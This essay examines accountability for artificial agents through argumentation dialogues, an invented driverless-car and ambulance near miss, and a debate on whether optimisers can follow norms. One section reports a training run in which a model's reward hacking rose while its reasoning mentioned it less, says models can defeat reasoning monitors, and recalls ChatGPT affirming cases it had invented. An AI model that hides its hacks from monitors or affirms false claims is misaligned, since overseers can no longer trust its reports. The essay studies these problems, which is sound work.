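Accountability could also help the speedboats that have secrets, because an agent answers to a particular party. A boat that gave way to protect a passenger's identity could later reveal that identity to an investigator without telling the other boat. The investigator could then tell whether the boat had stayed silent honestly or to deceive, which the other boat could not do.

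### From a bad outcome to a remedy

*Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) continues this research and describes the whole process from a failure to its repair. Accountability has no settled definition. The paper cites a review that found 113 conceptions of it in 217 articles on non-governmental organisations, but most conceptions include a relationship between an *accountor*, who answers questions, and an *accountee*, who asks them and passes judgement.

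The process starts when the accountee notices a failure or a poor result. A result can be less than ideal without being poor. If a taxi driver estimates that a trip to the airport will take 20 to 30 minutes, a passenger who arrives after 25 has no grounds to complain, even if 20 was possible. If the taxi arrives 31 minutes late, the passenger has to decide whether an inquiry is worth the trouble, which may depend on whether they missed an expensive flight.

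The accountor first gives an account of what it did, which the two parties then debate. The accountee can ask why the accountor acted as it did and what would have happened with different facts, plans or norms. Finally, the accountee reaches a judgement and chooses any remedies. It can impose a sanction, order compensation, take steps to prevent a repetition or have the accountor put right the failed service. A remedy doesn't require fault. For example, a tribunal may find that a contractor followed every safety regulation and still recommend new regulations.

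Cranefield and Oren illustrate this with a fictional earthquake. A robot carrying supplies makes way for a rescue robot, meets an obstacle missing from its map and arrives hours late. The human operator asks why it didn't request a new aerial map. The robot's norm allowed a request only if the current map was at least a day old, and this one was two hours old. The operator lowers the threshold to one hour and sends a drone with the urgent supplies. A what-if question would confirm that the new threshold would have allowed the request, but not that a new map would have shown the obstacle in time.

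The operator also orders the mapping drones to fly more often and postpone their maintenance. A few days later several of them stop working, so the remedy from one inquiry has caused the next failure. A supervisor holds the operator to account and finds that nobody consulted a technician. Cranefield and Oren warn that inquiries tend to add procedures for everybody, and they recommend aiming remedies at the agents that need them.

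"Encoding Human Regulations as a Shared Culture for Artificial Agents Through Argumentation Dialogues" sets a research agenda and reports no experiments. It does not specify the protocol for the debate, which would have to combine persuasion with requests for information and joint investigation, while X-CORE's dialogue game covers only persuasion.

### A near miss at the junction

The red-light case can show how much a stored X-CORE dialogue would help such an inquiry. The details are invented. A driverless car approaches a junction on green while an ambulance approaches on red. The culture has the motion μ, "I have right of way", and the arguments *red*, *emergency* and *no-call*, each attacking the one before it.

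The ambulance opens with μ. The car replies with *red*, the ambulance with *emergency*, and the car with *no-call*. The ambulance has no reply to *no-call*, so it brakes hard and stops half a metre from the car. It had in fact been on a call for 25 seconds, but the car's information about its status was 40 seconds old and so predated the call. A traffic authority investigates the car's conduct.

| Question | Answer | Where the answer comes from |
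|---|---|---|
| Why didn't the car give way? | The ambulance was on red and, by the car's information, not on a call | Stored dialogue |
| Did the ambulance claim an exemption? | Yes, as an emergency vehicle | Stored dialogue |
| Why did the exemption fail? | *No-call* attacks *emergency* | Stored dialogue and culture |
| What was the basis for *no-call*? | A status record 40 seconds old | Log of the verifier's inputs |
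| Was the ambulance on a call? | Yes | Dispatcher's records |
| What if the car's information had been current? | The ambulance would have won | A new run of the dialogue |
| Would that have prevented the near miss? | Only if the car could have stopped in time | Motion data and a simulation |
| Why didn't the car request a newer status? | Its program had no such step | The car's software |
| Is a 40-second-old record good enough? | The authority has to decide | Safety standards and judgement |

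The stored dialogue, together with the culture, answers the first three questions. It correctly explains the car's decision but contains no sign that the decision rested on a false claim. Detecting the false claim requires a log of each verifier's inputs and a source outside the car.

The what-if question about current information has a definite answer because neither player would have a choice of moves. The car could no longer play *no-call*, and it has no other reply to *emergency*. On the single-lane bridge, the bus picks one of two objections at random, so a new run could produce a different winner even with the same facts, and an investigator would have to examine every possible course of the dialogue. To find out whether the car could have stopped, the authority would need a list of the car's possible trajectories, like the one used to audit the ships.

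To prevent this from happening again, the authority could require the verifier of *no-call* to return False whenever the status is more than five seconds old. Verifiers are not part of the culture, so the operator could make this change in one car without affecting the standard it shares with other vehicles. The car would then sometimes give way to ambulances that were not on a call. If the operator had logged the verifiers' inputs, the authority could rerun past disputes under the new limit and count how often this would have happened.

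### When the stated reason is not the real one

An explanation is faithful if the reasons it gives are the ones that produced the action. The result of an X-CORE dialogue determines what the artificial agent does next, so the moves in the dialogue are faithful to the agent's decision even when one of them is false, as with *no-call*. This holds only for the artificial agent, because in Busy Barracks software argued on the player's behalf, and the dialogue record gives no evidence of why the player moved.

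A language model can give an explanation for its action that has little to do with why it acted. Asking it more questions may not help, because the answers come from the same model. Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, recalls the American court case *Mata v. Avianca*, in which lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it had said they were.

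Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, which could give an investigator a record to examine, but Google found that training can make this record less reliable. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, that put pressure directly on the written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results, which concern reward hacking, where a model takes a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task properly.

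During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was improving. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks rose in proportion to the signs, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46.

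In a comparable run without access to the model's reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's view that pressure on the reasoning made the model mention its hacks less. The model still mentioned almost two-thirds of its hacks at the end, and one small run cannot establish how often released models leave out their real reasons. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi quotes Google's policy of not training directly against the monitors that read its models' reasoning. He also concludes from the report that Argon's reasoning is readable by default, but that the model can often defeat such monitoring when motivated to, though it then performs somewhat worse on hard tasks.

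These results matter for sanctions. Cranefield and Oren expect the prospect of a sanction to make agents perform better. But if an accountee punishes a learning agent for what it admits, the agent may learn to stop admitting it. It seems safer to base sanctions on what the agent did, as established by evidence it did not write.

An investigator can also test a stated reason by changing the fact it cites. Suppose a car's stated reason for braking is a pedestrian. Engineers can remove the pedestrian from the recording and replay the scene. If the car brakes just as hard, the pedestrian was not needed to produce the action. The replay doesn't reveal the real reason, and it requires a recording good enough to reproduce the car's inputs.

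Another approach is to take the decision away from the language model. Dignum and Dignum suggest starting with a traditional agent, which has explicit goals and plans, and using language models for parts of the work, such as the practical details of a complex action. The agent then checks the result against what it expected. In the same way, a language model could choose arguments in an X-CORE dialogue while a separate program acted on the outcome, so the dialogue would again contain the steps that determined the action. However, if the model also supplied the facts for the verifiers, its mistakes would enter the dialogue as verified arguments.

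### Can an optimiser be governed by norms?

Sarma argues that better records cannot make a language model accountable, because a system that optimises can follow rules but cannot be governed by norms. A rule here is an explicit constraint, such as a ban on a certain output. A norm is a standard that also applies in situations no rule anticipated, such as not asserting anything without sufficient evidence.

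According to Sarma, a system governed by norms must treat some boundaries as absolute, so that no benefit can outweigh them. It must also be able to stop when such a boundary is under threat, whatever it would gain by continuing. The signal to stop has to come from outside the system's ordinary reasoning. Otherwise, a system whose reasoning had gone wrong would have to use that same reasoning to detect the error, and each monitor added to check it would need another monitor.

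Sarma claims that training on human feedback rules out both capacities. It combines accuracy, politeness, safety and other values into a single reward, so enough of one can always outweigh another. If accuracy is worth 100 points, the system will give it up for 101 points of user satisfaction. The system also always picks the option with the best score, so it never stops on principle.

If the first claim is meant to cover all optimisers, the strict version of Alcaraz's taxi is a counterexample. It uses rewards only to choose among the actions with the fewest expected violations, so raising the reward for an illegal stop from 100 to a million would not change its choice. Sarma objects that any system which ranks its goals must at some point turn from the first goal to the second, and that this point reveals how much of one it will give up for the other. That is true of the tolerant taxi, but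 the strict one accepts no extra expected violations for any reward. It does lack the second capacity, because when every available action breaks a norm, it takes the one with the fewest expected violations and carries on.

A stronger reply is to challenge the premise that maximising an objective determines everything a language model does. That premise describes training better than use. A deployed model runs the mechanisms that training produced, normally without calculating a reward for each answer, and these mechanisms need not pursue the reward themselves. Sarma draws the same distinction for people, arguing that evolution selected for fitness but produced minds that follow their own logic instead of maximising fitness. If selection could give people the capacity to stop at a boundary, the claim that training could never give it to a model needs further argument.

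Sarma's main evidence is that language models agree with users' false statements, write reasoning that did not lead to their conclusions, and make claims without evidence, as ChatGPT did in *Mata v. Avianca*. But people also do all of these things, and Sarma counts a person's lapse as failing to use a capacity they still have, so lapses alone cannot show that models lack that capacity. This argument doesn't show that any current model has it, either.

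The objection does not apply to X-CORE, because its dialogues do not maximise anything. Its arguments bind absolutely, but they are rules in Sarma's sense and cover only what the encoder anticipated. The car at the junction had no rule about old information and did not question the old information it had. Sarma leaves open whether norms could govern a system that combines an optimiser with another component, but regards external filters as a way of managing an instrument.

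Most of the process Cranefield and Oren describe can proceed even if the objection is unresolved. An accountee can still check whether an agent's replies match the evidence and whether its behaviour changes after a remedy. The objection matters more for deciding who is responsible.

### Explanation and liability

Explaining an action is different from being liable for it. Cranefield and Oren cite the example of a bus passenger who leaves the seat between two strangers empty, and the strangers later marry. The passenger is partly responsible for the marriage, but nobody can demand an account of it. Liability depends on rules that attach consequences to conduct, and those consequences can fall on someone who took no part in the decision.

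The car explains the near miss by saying that its information was out of date. This helps to identify who might be liable but does not settle liability. The manufacturer wrote a verifier that sets no limit on the age of information, the operator may have used a slow connection, and the dispatcher's service may have sent the update late. A lawyer would also have to examine the contracts, the safety standards and the relevant statute. If the Californian police sent the manufacturer a notice of non-compliance, the car's explanation could help the manufacturer contest it, but the manufacturer would still have to answer the notice.

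Sarma assigns responsibility to people in every case. Designers answer for the architecture, deployers for the setting in which they use it, and operators for checking its output. In this view, there is no "responsibility gap" between people and machines, because a machine without the capacity for norms cannot bear any of the responsibility. This is a philosophical argument, not a description of any country's law. In practice, the designer, deployer and operator can each still blame the other two, which researchers who study organisations call the problem of many hands.

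An accountee can still sanction the agent in a limited sense by withdrawing a power it has delegated. The traffic authority could bar the car from using *no-call* until the operator fixes the verifier. This would protect other ambulances, but any compensation would have to come from a person or a company.

The company that might have to pay may also write the verifiers, choose what the log contains and design the explanations. It would have a reason to leave damaging information out of the record. Regulators could reduce this conflict of interest by deciding in advance what the questions will cover and having an independent body store the dialogues and the verifiers' inputs. Investigators would still need evidence from other sources. In the near miss, for example, only the dispatcher's records showed that the ambulance was on a call.
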